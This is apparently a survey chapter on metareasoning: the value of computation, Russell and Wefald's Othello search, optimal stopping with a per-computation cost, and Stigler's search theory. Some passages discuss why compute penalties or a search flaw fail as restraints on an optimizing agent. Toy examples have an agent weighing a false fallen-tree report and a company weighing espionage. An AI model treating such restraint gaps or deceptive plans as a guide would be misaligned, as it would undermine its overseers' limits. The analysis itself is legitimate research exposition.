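The best of these times is 144 seconds. Finishing the calculation is worse than not starting it, because by then the ventilator has lost much of its benefit, and the minimum probability of failure that justifies using it has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

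The method in the paper does better than computing for a fixed time, because the system rechecks the expected value of computation after each round. If the bounds on the probability are 0.45 and 0.575 after 72 seconds, the whole range is above the threshold. Further computing would make the probability more exact without changing the recommendation, so the system should stop and recommend the ventilator.

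In tests with sample cases and estimated utilities, Horvitz and colleagues found that the bounds could settle the decision well before the calculation finished, and that a large fraction of the benefit of a perfect answer came early. They described these results as preliminary. The tests on the medical network used one piece of evidence at a time and involved no patients, so they support the method of deciding when to stop more than any claim about medicine.

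### A real cost and a cost added as restraint

The delay in the ventilator problem harms the patient, whom the system is there to help, so the comprehensive value is the goal itself. A devoted physician with the same slow computer would also stop after two or three minutes, and she would be trying just as hard to save the patient.

Horvitz therefore asked expert physicians how quickly an answer loses value. Their estimates could be wrong, because how quickly such patients deteriorate is a matter of fact. It also follows that the system should stop early only while computing is slow. Horvitz required its answers to approach the best possible ones as the available resources approach what the full calculation needs. On a computer that could finish the calculation in a second, the system should complete it every time, as the patient would want.

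A designer who hopes to make the system less extreme could instead add a penalty for computing that doesn't correspond to any loss for the patient. Suppose the penalty is a further 5 points for every 36 seconds. The system then acts at once and recommends the ventilator, the option it ranks highest before doing any more work. The patient's expected utility is 74.0, when it could have been 75.9. The penalty makes the system think less but doesn't change how it chooses, and no medical fact determines how large the penalty should be.

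Suppose the bidding company's owners want it to compete honestly and add such a charge to every fact it acquires. The company would first stop studying its own cost, even at a small charge, because that study is worth at most 2/96. It would keep paying to learn the rival bid until the charge passed 27/96, or $281,250. A penalty on espionage alone would work better, but the owners could set one only if they already knew they wanted to prevent espionage.

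## Russell and Wefald's Othello program

In the ventilator problem, the system ran one long calculation and had to decide when to stop it. A program that plays a board game can run thousands of small calculations, one for each position it might examine, so it must decide which to run as well as when to stop. In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, of the University of California, Berkeley, developed a method for making both decisions. They tried it on Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and capture each other's discs by trapping them in lines. In 1991 they set out the general theory in an article, *Principles of Metareasoning*, and a book, *Do the Right Thing*.

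### The net value of a computation

Russell and Wefald treated a computation as an action. Like a move on the board it has consequences, but they are indirect: it uses up time, and it may change which move the program plays. Its net value is the value of computation that the traveler weighed, with the cost set by the time taken:

V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|)

S is the computation, |S| is the time it takes, and TC converts that time into lost utility. Δ(S) is the benefit, which depends on the other symbols in this table. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of the book's third chapter, defines these symbols.

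| Symbol | Meaning | In a game |
|---|---|---|
| A | An action in the world | A legal move |
| U(A) | The intrinsic utility of A, which ignores the time spent choosing it | The chance of winning after the move |
| α | The action with the highest estimated utility so far | The move the program would play now |
| β₁ | The action with the next highest estimate | The closest rival move |
| α_S | The action with the highest estimate after running S | The move the program would play after S |
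| Δ(S) | U(α_S) − U(α) | The gain from playing the new move instead of the old one |

If the program would play the same move before and after S, then α_S and α are the same move and Δ(S) is zero.

Suppose the current best move has an estimated 0.60 chance of winning and a rival move has 0.55. Searching the positions that follow the rival move has a 0.2 chance of raising its estimate to 0.75 and otherwise lowers it to 0.50. These results average 0.55, the current estimate, as they must if the program's forecast is consistent. If the estimate rises to 0.75, the program switches moves and gains 0.15; otherwise it plays the move it would have played anyway. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the search is worth running only if the delay lowers the chance of winning by less than that. If each second of delay lowers it by 0.005, a four-second search lowers it by 0.02 and has a net value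 of +0.01.

Searching the current best move can also be useful. Suppose the search has a 0.25 chance of lowering that move's estimated value from 0.60 to 0.45 and otherwise raises it to 0.65. Only the lower estimate would change the program's choice, making it switch to the rival at 0.55. The drop from 0.60 to 0.55 is not a loss caused by the search, because the old estimate was too high. Tolpin and Shimony (2011), in *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics*, make this explicit by comparing the old and new choices using the agent's beliefs after the computation. By that standard, switching gains 0.10, so the search has an expected benefit of 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.025.

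A real search has many possible results. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper first published in 1990, gives the general formula for the expected benefit of searching a rival move:

expected Δ(S) = ∫ₘ^∞ p(x) (x − m) dx

Here m is the estimate for the current best move, x is a possible new estimate for the rival move, and p(x) is the probability density of x. The integral starts at m because the program won't change its choice if the rival's estimate stays below m. Frank points out in *Rational partial state-graph search* that p(x) describes the program's estimate after the search, whereas earlier work had used probabilities for the true value of a position. A program can act only on its estimates, so whether a search is worthwhile depends on how they are likely to change.

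### Three simplifying assumptions

The exact value of a computation depends on what the program will compute afterwards. In Liu's account, it is an average over every sequence of further computations the program might run, weighted by the probability of each. With only ten computations available, there are 30,240 ordered sequences of five different ones. Russell and Wefald therefore simplified the calculation. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, later proved that choosing computations well is computationally hard in three settings that most real systems would have to handle.

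Under their single-step assumption, the program values each computation as if it will make its move immediately afterwards. It runs the computation with the highest value, then recalculates the values of all of them. This avoids considering sequences of computations, but it fails when changing the move takes two computations. Suppose each search of the rival move, estimated at 0.55, is equally likely to raise or lower that estimate by 0.04. One search can raise it only to 0.59, still below the current best move's 0.60, so the program assigns the search a benefit of zero. Two successes would raise it to 0.63. If each search costs 0.002 and the program runs the second only after a success, the two-search plan has an expected benefit of 0.0075 and an expected cost of 0.003.

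Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the one-step assumption "untenable in general" even as they built a program on it. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule favors another computation, so does the optimal policy, which considers whole sequences of computations. The one-step rule can therefore stop computing too early but never too late.

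Subtree independence is the assumption that each computation affects the estimate of only one move. Without it, the program would have to forecast how all its estimates might change together. The assumption fails in games where different moves can lead to the same position. Suppose the best move, at 0.60, and its rival, at 0.55, can both lead to a position that turns out to be better than it looked, so that both estimates rise by 0.10. A program that counts the position only toward the rival's estimate would calculate that the rival overtakes the best move by 0.05. In fact the best move rises to 0.70 and the rival to 0.65, so the search has no benefit.

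The formula also assumes that the cost of time is separate from the state of the world and from the action the agent eventually takes. This lets a program score positions with an ordinary method, without considering when it will reach them. The assumption is false in the ventilator problem, because delay lowers the utility of only one of the four outcomes. It can also be false in games with a time limit, where using an extra second matters little in the opening but can lose the game when the clock has almost run out.

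### How MGSS* chooses a move

Most game programs of the time used alpha-beta search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead. It scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is, and assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program. It saves work by skipping positions that cannot affect the result. If the program has found a move worth 0.60, and the opponent's first reply to a second move leads to a position worth 0.40, the program can skip the other replies, because the second move is worth at most 0.40.

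Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS*, takes its name from its meta-greedy, single-step way of choosing computations. It has no fixed depth. To choose a move, it does the following:

1. It generates every legal move and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function.
2. For each position at the edge of what it has examined, it estimates the net value of expanding that position, which means generating and scoring all the positions one move further on.
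3. If any expansion has a positive net value, it carries out the one with the highest, updates the estimates of the moves that lead there, and returns to step 2.
4. When no expansion has a positive net value, it plays the move with the highest estimate.

The second step needs an estimate of how much an expansion is likely to change a position's score. Russell and Wefald took this estimate from statistics they had gathered in advance on Othello positions, which reduces the time the program spends on metareasoning. The program would gain nothing if deciding whether to examine a position took longer than examining it.

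The program also saves effort by ruling out expansions that cannot change its move. Suppose its best move is worth 0.60, and the opponent has three replies to a rival move, leading to positions worth 0.55, 0.58 and 0.70 to the program. The rival is worth 0.55, because the opponent would choose that reply. Expanding the 0.58 or 0.70 position cannot raise the rival's value, because the opponent would still have the 0.55 reply. Expanding the 0.55 position could raise the rival to at most 0.58, because the opponent could switch to the 0.58 reply. That is still below 0.60, so the program does no more work on the rival. If the middle reply were worth 0.64 instead of 0.58, expanding the 0.55 position could raise the rival to at most 0.64, a gain of 0.04 over the current best move.

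This example also shows the flaw in the single-step assumption. If the 0.55 and 0.58 positions both turned out to be worth 0.65, the rival would be the better move, but the program would have to expand both positions to detect this, so it never does.

Alpha-beta search skips a position only if examining it could not change the result of the fixed-depth search. MGSS* also skips positions that might matter, but probably not enough to justify the time.

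### The matches against alpha-beta search

In their 1989 paper, Russell and Wefald reported that MGSS* soundly beat an alpha-beta program while expanding significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the difference in strength came from how they searched.

Russell's 1990 paper introduced an improved version, MGSS2, which generates the replies to a position one at a time. MGSS* had to generate them all, even if the first one showed that the position was worthless. To decide when it has seen enough, MGSS2 estimates what the remaining replies might do to the position's value:

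P(some remaining reply is worth less than m) = 1 − (1 − Q(m))ˡ

Here m is the lowest value among the replies the program has scored, l is the number it has not yet generated, and Q(m) is the probability that any one reply is worth less than m. If four replies remain and each has a 10 percent chance of being worse for the program than any so far, the probability that at least one is worse is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The formula treats the replies as independent, an approximation that Russell found adequate. Often a few replies are enough for a good estimate, which he described as a satisficing effect. The program satisfices only to save computation when estimating a position, and it still plays the move with the highest estimate.

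Russell tested MGSS2 against alpha-beta searches to depths of two and six moves. Both programs again used the same evaluation function, a slightly improved version of one from the Othello program BILL. Each game began from a randomly generated position, and the programs took turns playing black. For each depth, Russell adjusted the time cost so that MGSS2 played at least as well as its opponent.

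| Opponent's search depth | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions searched by MGSS2 | Positions searched by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth two MGSS2 needed about a fifth as many positions to play equally well, and at depth six about a sixtieth. The evidence that it played better at depth six is thin, because a given side would score 6–2 or better about 14 percent of the time if the players were equal, and Russell had tuned the time cost partly with the score in mind. He called the results preliminary. The saving in positions is much harder to attribute to luck.

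Examining fewer positions does not necessarily save time. Frank makes this point about the original MGSS*, whose running time grew faster than the number of positions it examined. Alpha-beta search does very little work per position. If its opponent examined 60 times as many positions, MGSS2 would save time only if it spent less than 60 times as long on each one, and Russell reported no running times.

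According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the simpler method, alpha-beta search, and its variants have dominated later Othello programs. *Othello is Solved* (2023) used the same kind of search to weakly solve the game, which means establishing the outcome of perfect play from the opening position. Russell had expected his method to gain more in games with more moves to choose from, such as Go. He also doubted that anyone could derive exact formulas like his for complicated real-world decisions, and suggested that programs could instead learn the value of a type of computation from how much it had improved past decisions.

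### Searching for a route with DTA*

Russell and Wefald applied the same theory to problems with no opponent, such as finding a short route or solving the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a frame. Prasangsit (1999) summarizes the chapter of their book on this work in *Application to Problem-Solving Search*. They started with RTA*, Richard Korf's method, which looks ahead to a preset depth, makes the move that seems to lead to the shortest solution, and then looks ahead again. They first simplified RTA* so that it could rule out poor moves sooner, and called the result SRTA*. Then they removed the fixed depth to create DTA*, which decides which positions to expand and when to stop.

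The estimates in these problems are costs, so lower is better. DTA* adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance remaining, which never exceeds the true distance. Looking further ahead can only raise the total or leave it unchanged. Searching a rival move is therefore useless, because it can't lower that move's estimate. A search can change the decision only if it raises the estimate for the current best move above the estimate for the rival.

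Suppose a robot's best first step leads to a route estimated at 20 meters, and the next best leads to one estimated at 22. The program has found two ways to continue from the best step, with estimates of 20 and 21 meters. Searching these further can change the robot's first step only if both estimates rise above 22. The program should search the 20-meter continuation first, because its estimate is less likely to rise that far. If it stays below 22, no result for the other continuation can change the first step, so this order takes the least work. Russell and Wefald called this hardest-first search.

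Russell and Wefald compared DTA* with SRTA* on the 15-puzzle, robot path planning and computer vision problems, with encouraging results. Like MGSS*, DTA* stops when the expected benefit of further search no longer justifies its cost.

### Measuring the saving in seconds

Tolpin and Shimony provide evidence about running time by applying Russell and Wefald's formula to constraint satisfaction problems, such as making a school timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. A solver fills in one entry at a time and backtracks when it gets stuck. It can backtrack less by estimating how many solutions remain after each possible entry and trying the most promising entry first, but computing the estimates can take so long that the solver is slower overall.

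Tolpin and Shimony's solver is meant to finish quickly, so the time an estimate saves can be compared directly with the time it takes, and nobody has to decide how many seconds a better answer is worth. The solver computes an estimate only when the expected time saved is greater than the time needed to compute it. On 14 benchmark problems, it computed about a tenth as many estimates as a solver that always computed them, and finished in about 45 percent of the time on average. Tolpin and Shimony tuned the method on these benchmarks, so a fairer test is the 100 random problems they solved afterwards with the setting fixed. On those, the solver that always computed estimates took 1.75 times as long as theirs, and one that used a simple rule of thumb took 2.16 times as long.

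They did not claim that their model of the search was accurate, only that even a crude model could produce a significant saving.

### What the Othello program maximizes

MGSS* maximizes the estimated value of the move it plays minus a penalty for the time it takes to choose. The penalty affects which positions it examines and when it stops, but not the evaluation function or the rule that it plays the move with the highest estimate.

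In Russell's matches, the time cost controlled how strongly the program played. Nothing outside the game depended on how long the program computed, so he could set the time cost to suit the opponent. MGSS2 searched about eight times as many positions in the match against the deeper opponent, although that match had half as many games. A higher time cost would lead the program to make more mistakes, but not to aim for narrower wins.

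MGSS2 matched or beat the six-move alpha-beta search because it searched where doing so was most likely to improve its move. Alpha-beta limited to 76,371 positions could not have looked anywhere near six moves ahead. This selectivity made MGSS2 a stronger maximizer for the amount of searching it did. Russell and Subramanian cite the standard that Russell and Wefald proposed for whole programs, bounded optimality, which is based on how well a program does given the machine it runs on.

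Even with no penalty for using time, MGSS* would stop searching as soon as no single expansion could change its move, as in the example of the 0.55 and 0.58 replies. It would stop because of an error in estimating the value of computation, though an observer might mistake this for moderation. Frank describes a later method by Eric Baum and Warren Smith that drops the single-step assumption and keeps searching past this point. A safety measure that relied on the error would stop working once someone corrected it.

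The benefit formula also favors long shots. Suppose the program has a move valued at 0.60 and a strange alternative valued at 0.30, which has a 10 percent chance of turning out to be worth 0.99 and is otherwise worth about 0.22. Searching the alternative has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 0.39, or 0.039, compared with 0.03 for searching the rival at 0.55. If both searches take the same time, the program therefore examines the strange move first. If that move turns out to be bad, as is likely, the program loses only time, because it can still play the move at 0.60.

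In Othello, the strange move is at worst a bad move, because the rules limit the program to legal ones. The traveler's plans are not limited in this way. At a price of 1, she has stopped working out ordinary itineraries. But suppose she now thinks of falsely reporting a fallen tree. She gives this plan a one in five chance of being worth 99.4, and otherwise expects it to be no better than the coast route at 88. Working out the details then has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 11.4, or 2.28, which is more than the price, so she works them out.

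## The optimal policy when each computation has a fixed cost

Russell and Wefald's Othello program valued each search as if it were the last one before the move, because planning a whole sequence of searches was too hard. In a paper first presented in 2012, Hay, Russell and colleagues asked which sequence of computations is best overall for an agent when every computation has the same cost c.

### Thinking as a Markov decision process

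A Markov decision process models a series of choices under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each step. The probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that affects them.

Suppose a game program must choose between two moves. The first is familiar and wins half the time. The second is new, and its winning rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The program can simulate the new move by playing out a random game from the position it leads to and recording who wins. Hay and colleagues call each option an "arm", after the lever of a slot machine. This is their one-armed problem, because only one arm is uncertain.

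| Part of the process | In the one-armed problem |
|---|---|
| State | The results of the simulations so far, such as win, loss, win |
| Actions | Run another simulation, or stop and play a move |
| Probabilities | The chance that the next simulation is a win, given the results so far |
| Rewards | −c for each simulation, and on stopping, the estimated chance of winning with the better-looking move |

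After s wins in n simulations, the estimate for the new move is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose c is 0.001 and the results are win, loss, win. The estimate is 3/5, so a program that stops here plays the new move, with an expected net utility of 0.6 − 0.003 = 0.597. If the results are loss, loss, win, the estimate is 2/5, so the program plays the familiar move, with an expected net utility of 0.5 − 0.003 = 0.497.

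A policy is a rule that fixes what the program does in every state, and its value is the total reward it collects on average. Under any policy, a run consists of some number of simulations, N, each of which earns −c, and then one stop, which earns the highest estimate at that point. The value is the average of the sum:

V = E[−c × N + highest estimate on stopping]

E means the average over all the results the simulations might have. N is inside it because the results determine when the program stops.

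The optimal policy maximizes a single number, V, the expected combined utility. The cost c applies only to N, so it does not affect how the program picks its move, just as in Othello.

### How much computation is worth running

The formula for V gives a limit on how much the optimal policy computes. Stopping at once is one of the available policies, so the optimal policy must be at least as good. Also, no set of simulations can improve the decision more than perfect information would, by the same reasoning as Good's proof. Let U₀ be the highest estimate now, and P the expected utility with perfect information. Then:

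U₀ ≤ V ≤ P − c × E[N]

Rearranging this gives the theorem of Hay and colleagues:

E[N] ≤ (P − U₀) / c

The numerator is Howard's value of perfect information. In his bidding problem, knowing both the cost and the rival bid was worth 29/96 of a million dollars, or about $302,000. If the company can commission studies at $10,000 each, it buys at most about 30 on average under the optimal policy. For the game program, the new move is better than the familiar one half the time, and when it is better, it wins three quarters of its games on average. If the new move's true winning rate were known, the program would win 0.625 of its games instead of 0.5. That information is worth 0.125, so if each simulation has a cost of 0.001, the optimal policy runs at most 125 simulations on average.

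The numerator also shows how the stakes affect the amount of computation. Suppose a win is worth 1,000 instead of 1. Then:

E[−c × N + 1,000 × highest estimate] = 1,000 × E[−(c / 1,000) × N + highest estimate]

The factor of 1,000 at the front multiplies the value of every policy equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The best policy depends only on the ratio of the stakes to the cost of each computation, so a program playing for 1,000 at a cost of c behaves exactly like one playing for 1 at a cost of c/1,000.

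The traveler example shows the same effect. At a computation cost of 1, she stopped with the coast route because the expected gain from evaluating another itinerary was only 0.9. If the dinner is her sister's wedding and all her utilities are ten times as large, the expected gain is 9, so she keeps evaluating itineraries until she finds a better route, which takes ten on average.

This is a problem for a designer who sets a price to restrain an agent. A price that limits the agent to a few simulations on minor decisions will allow far more on important ones, where restraint matters most. A compute budget sets the same limit however important the decision is.

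### The limit in the one-armed problem

The theorem limits only the average. For the one-armed problem, Hay and colleagues also found a limit that holds in every run. Let λ be the winning rate of the familiar move. After n simulations, suppose the estimate for the new move is m. Another win would raise it by (1 − m)/(n + 3), and another loss would lower it by m/(n + 3). The result is useful only if it moves the estimate past λ and changes the program's choice. It is most useful when m equals λ, because then a win, which has probability λ, improves the choice by the full (1 − λ)/(n + 3). So:

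expected gain from one more simulation ≤ λ(1 − λ) / (n + 3)

Once this limit falls to c, no single simulation is worth more than its price, and because n only grows, none ever will be again. A longer series of simulations doesn't help either. The last simulation in the series would not repay its price, so the program should drop it. The one before it is then the last, and the same argument applies. Hay and colleagues prove the general version of this, that the optimal policy stops wherever the one-step rule would stop now and in every state that could follow. The optimal policy therefore runs at most this many simulations:

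λ(1 − λ) / c − 3

When λ is 0.5, that is 247 simulations at a price of 0.001 and 24,997 at a price of 0.00001.

Most runs should be much shorter. Suppose, for comparison, that the program has to fix the number of simulations in advance.

| Simulations | Chance of winning | Chance of winning minus cost, at c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.581 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.597 |
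| 9 | 0.614 | 0.605 |
| 25 | 0.620 | 0.595 |
| 247 | 0.624 | 0.377 |

The best fixed number of simulations is 9. If the cost per simulation falls by a factor of 100, to 0.00001, the upper limit rises about 100 times, but the best fixed number rises only about 12 times, to 109, because each additional simulation improves the decision less than the one before. The optimal policy does at least as well as any fixed number, since it can stop when the results are lopsided and continue when they are close.

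Finding the optimal policy also takes computation, which c doesn't include. The usual method starts from the longest possible runs and works backwards through every combination of wins and losses. There are about 31,000 combinations for the larger value of c and about 312 million for the smaller one. Hay and colleagues recommend the exact method where each simulation has a high cost or the decision is critical.

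Computing the optimal policy is infeasible for harder problems. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, cites a proof by Lin and others that, for a general class of problems, choosing computations optimally is harder than solving the original problem. He expects that perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none, because it would reach the same decision with more computation, and that a little metareasoning can be better than either. He compares this to training a neural network, where many rough adjustments usually work better than a few precise ones.

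### Why the one-step rule stops too soon

The one-step rule ignores what two computations could achieve together, a minor flaw in Othello but a severe one in the one-armed problem. Suppose the first simulation is a win, so the estimate for the new move is 2/3. A loss would lower it to 1/2, level with the familiar move. Since no single result can make the familiar move look better, the one-step value of another simulation is zero. It is also zero if the first simulation is a loss. The rule therefore never runs more than one simulation, even if c is a billionth.

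Two more simulations would be worth running. After the first win, the chance that the next two are both losses is one in six. The estimate would then be 0.4, and the program would gain 0.1 by switching to the familiar move. The expected gain is 0.0167, while the two simulations cost at most 0.002 when c is 0.001.

The problem gets worse as results accumulate, because one more result hardly changes an average of several hundred. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *VOI-aware MCTS*, note that this often makes the one-step value zero, so they instead estimate the value of using all the remaining simulations on a single move. Hay and colleagues' similar blinkered policy considers any number of further simulations, but only of one move at a time. It splits a problem with 25 moves into 25 one-armed problems, each comparing one move with the best of the others. Its estimates of the value of a computation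 are never lower than the one-step rule's and never higher than the true optimal values.

### Spending more than the decision is worth

Hay and colleagues show that an optimal agent can spend more on making a decision than the decision is worth.

In their example, the familiar move still wins half its games. The new move wins either a third or two thirds of its games, with equal probability. Each simulated win doubles the odds that it wins two thirds, and each loss halves them, so the program only needs to track the difference between wins and losses. If c is 0.005, the optimal policy is to continue until wins and losses differ by two. If wins are ahead, the estimate for the new move is 0.6 and the program plays it. Otherwise it plays the familiar move. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, and the expected combined utility is 0.532. The one-step rule would get 0.523, and a program that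 ran no simulations would get 0.5.

Perfect information about the new move would raise the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.583, so it is worth 0.083, about the cost of 17 simulations. But the first two simulations cancel out with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but a win then a loss has probability 2/9, and so does a loss then a win.) The program is then back in the state it started in. It can't recover the cost of those two simulations, and the next two are worth as much as the first two were, so it should continue. In about 0.15 percent of runs, the first eight pairs all cancel out. The program has then run 16 simulations and will run at least two more, at a total cost of at least 0.09, which is more than the perfect information was worth.

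This can go on indefinitely, although each further tie is less likely. A fixed cost per computation limits how much an agent computes on average, but not on any one occasion. Hay and colleagues note that a designer can add a deadline or budget by making the state include the time or money already spent.

### The other options affect what to compute

Suppose an agent must choose one of three options. Option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The value of option C is already known. The agent can learn the exact value of A, B, or both, at a cost of 0.2 each.

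If C is worth 0, the agent should investigate A first. If A turns out badly, the agent can still choose B, which is worth 1 on average. This plan is worth 1.05, compared with 1.01 for investigating B first. If C is worth 1, the agent should investigate B first, because C is now a good alternative if B turns out badly. Starting with B is then worth 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with A. If C is worth 1.35 or more, the agent should choose C without investigating anything, although B still has an even chance of being worth 1.75.

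No method that scores each option using only what the agent knows about that option can reproduce this change of order. Hay and colleagues contrast this with slot-machine problems, where a theorem by John Gittins shows that such scores are enough.

### Simulations are not slot machines

The difference matters because the most successful game programs of the time borrowed their search method from slot-machine problems. A gambler with several machines wants to win as much as possible over many pulls, so each pull both earns money and tells the gambler something about the machine. A standard method called UCB1 gives each machine a score and pulls the one with the highest:

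score = average result + k√(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls on this machine, and k is a constant, usually chosen by trial. The second term favors machines that the gambler has rarely tried. Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of positions by playing out simulated games and gradually builds a tree of the positions it has reached. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári developed UCT, a version of this search that uses UCB1 at each position in the tree to decide which move to simulate next.

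A simulated loss does the program no more harm than a simulated win, however, since only the real move affects the game. Hay and colleagues argue that UCB1 therefore examines bad-looking moves too rarely, and that it has no rule for stopping. Tolpin and Shimony make the same objection in terms of regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best one. UCB1 keeps the total regret of all the pulls low, but a game program needs only the final choice to have low regret. In many cases, a method with lower total regret has higher regret in its final choice.

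Hay and colleagues tested the policies on simulated problems with 25 options, each with a random winning rate, over 1,000 trials and a wide range of simulation costs. They scored each policy by how far its chosen option fell short of the best one, plus the cost of its simulations. The blinkered policy did significantly better than all the others. The one-step rule stopped improving as the cost per simulation fell, because it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. UCB1 did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule, so it must also have been choosing the wrong options to simulate.

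In a second test every method had the same fixed number of simulations, from 200 to 2,000, so none had to decide when to stop. UCB1 did considerably worse at every number of simulations than methods that estimated the value of information. Tolpin and Shimony got the same result with 32 options and 32 to 1,024 simulations, repeating each test 10,000 times. Because these problems fit the theory exactly, the tests show that UCB1 is the wrong method for this kind of choice, but not how much that matters in a real game.

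### The Go matches

Go is a better test of that. A Go program doesn't know in advance how likely different winning rates are, so Hay and colleagues used an upper limit on the value of simulating a rival move:

value per simulation ≤ (2(1 − x) / n) × e^(−1.37(x − y)²n)

Here x is the average result of the best-looking move, y is the average result of the rival, and n is the number of times the program has simulated the rival. If x is 0.6 and y is 0.5, the limit is about 0.0000083 per simulation when n is 400 and about 0.00000036 when n is 600. If each simulation costs 0.000001, the program would still consider the rival worth simulating when n is 400, but not when n is 600. The program plays the best-looking move once no move, including that one, is worth simulating further.

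They added this rule to the UCT engine of Pachi, a strong open-source Go program, and played it against the original engine on a 9×9 board. The rule chose only the first move of each simulated game, and UCT chose the rest. Each side had the same allowance of simulations per move and could save unused simulations for later moves.

With the cost of each computation set at 0.000001, the modified program won more often than the original at almost every allowance. It did best at 10,000 simulations per move, where it won 64 percent of 1,000 games. Luck is very unlikely to explain that margin, though Hay and colleagues chose the cost by trying several values in the same kind of match. They also left out Pachi's more powerful engines, whose extra features would have made the comparison harder to interpret. The advantage was largest at intermediate allowances, because stopping early led to poor moves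 when there were few simulations, and the saved simulations added little to later moves when there were many.

The cost has a different purpose here from the cost of delay in the ventilator problem. The only cost of a simulation to the Go program is that it leaves one fewer for later moves. The right cost to set is therefore the value of an extra simulation at a later move. Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate this accurately, so they used the cost that won the most games. It made the program stop simulating sooner on some moves so that it would play better overall.

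### Later work on tree search

The theorems apply to a choice between separate options. A game tree is more complicated because, as Tuisov notes, a computation in a tree both updates existing estimates and makes new computations possible further down. The Go program avoided this difficulty by using UCT for everything after the first move.

This approach misses the value of being able to think again later, as Sezener and Dayan (2020) explain in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*. Suppose one room contains two closed boxes and another contains five. Each box contains a random sum between $0 and $100, and you must choose a room and then take one box. If you must choose the box blindly, both rooms are worth $50. If you can look inside all the boxes once you're in the room, the first room is worth about $67 and the second about $83. Similarly, having many uncertain continuations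 can make a position more valuable, because the program can think again when it gets there. Sezener and Dayan call a value static if it assumes no further computation and dynamic if it assumes the program will resolve all its uncertainty, and the true value lies between the two.

They also correct the usual formula for the value of a computation, which gives a positive value only if the result might change the program's next move. But a simulation may improve the program's prospects without changing that move, by revealing a better way to follow it up, and the corrected formula counts this improvement.

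Sezener and Dayan tested their methods against UCT, the method of Hay and colleagues, and two others. In artificial trees with 128 uncertain endpoints and at most 128 simulations, the static version did best when the endpoints' values were correlated and tied with one other method when they were not. In peg solitaire on a small board, the static version did best with few simulations. With many, the dynamic version tied for best with a method based on Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. Both versions need a lot of computation to choose each simulation, so they recommend them only where the simulations themselves do too.

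Other researchers have given up on finding the best order of computations. *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024) uses Thompson sampling on the branches of a search tree and bounds the method's regret after a finite number of simulations. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay started from UCT and trained a program to choose its own computations. The program beat UCT at the board game Hex when few computations were allowed.

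All of this work on games gives every computation the same cost. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, let the cost depend on where the agent is. Their example is a robot that must cross a radioactive area and receives a dose of radiation while it stops to plan. To minimize its total cost, it should plan in the safer places and cross the dangerous ones without pausing. A one-step rule can't do this because it doesn't consider that planning a few meters further on would expose the robot to less radiation. Budd and colleagues put planning and moving into a single Markov decision process with one total cost, and trained a program on many examples to choose between them. The program outperformed several other methods in two kinds of simulated environment, though they assumed that the planner has an accurate model of its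 surroundings.

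## Optimal search with a search cost, and Simon's satisficing

Finding the best sequence of computations is too hard for most problems. For one simple kind of search, though, a few lines of algebra are enough to find it, and an agent that follows it behaves exactly like one of Simon's satisficers.

The agent is George Stigler's buyer of a second-hand car. McMillan and Rothschild (1994) credit Stigler's 1961 paper with introducing search theory, the branch of economics about people who must look for prices before they can buy or sell. In that paper, Stigler complained that information "occupies a slum dwelling in the town of economics".

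### The value of one more look

Suppose the buyer scores every car on its price and condition, from 0 for the worst deal on the market to 1 for the best. Each car he goes to see is equally likely to score anything in between. The difference between 0 and 1 is worth $5,000 to him. Each look has a cost c on the same scale, so if the fare and the lost afternoon come to $100, c is 0.02. Sellers hold their cars, so he can go back to any he has seen.

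Let v be the best score so far. The next car beats it with probability 1 − v, and when it does, the improvement averages (1 − v)/2. Multiplying the two gives:

expected gain from one more look = (1 − v)² / 2

This is Russell and Wefald's formula for the benefit of a search, with every score equally likely. The buyer should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

(1 − v)² / 2 = c, so v = 1 − √(2c)

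When c is 0.02, v is 0.80. The buyer takes the first car that scores at least 0.80. One car in five does, so he looks at five on average.

He follows the one-step rule, which made the Othello program stop too soon. The rule is optimal here because the best car he has seen can't get worse, and once another look isn't worth its cost, no later look will be either.

Stigler's buyer instead decided in advance how many sellers to visit, then bought from the cheapest. At $100 a look, his best choice is six. The best of six cars scores 0.86 on average, or 0.74 after subtracting the cost of the looks. A buyer who decides after each car whether to keep looking averages 0.80 after costs, because he can stop early when he is lucky.

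### When looking gets cheaper

The buyer with a threshold of 0.80 behaves as a satisficer with the same threshold would. He takes the first car that meets his standard, and an observer would think he doesn't care whether there is a better one.

If the cars move online and a look costs $1 instead of $100, his standard changes.

| Cost of a look | Threshold | Average number of looks | Average score of the car he buys | Average score minus cost of looking |
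|---|---|---|---|---|
| $625 (c = 0.125) | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| $100 (c = 0.02) | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
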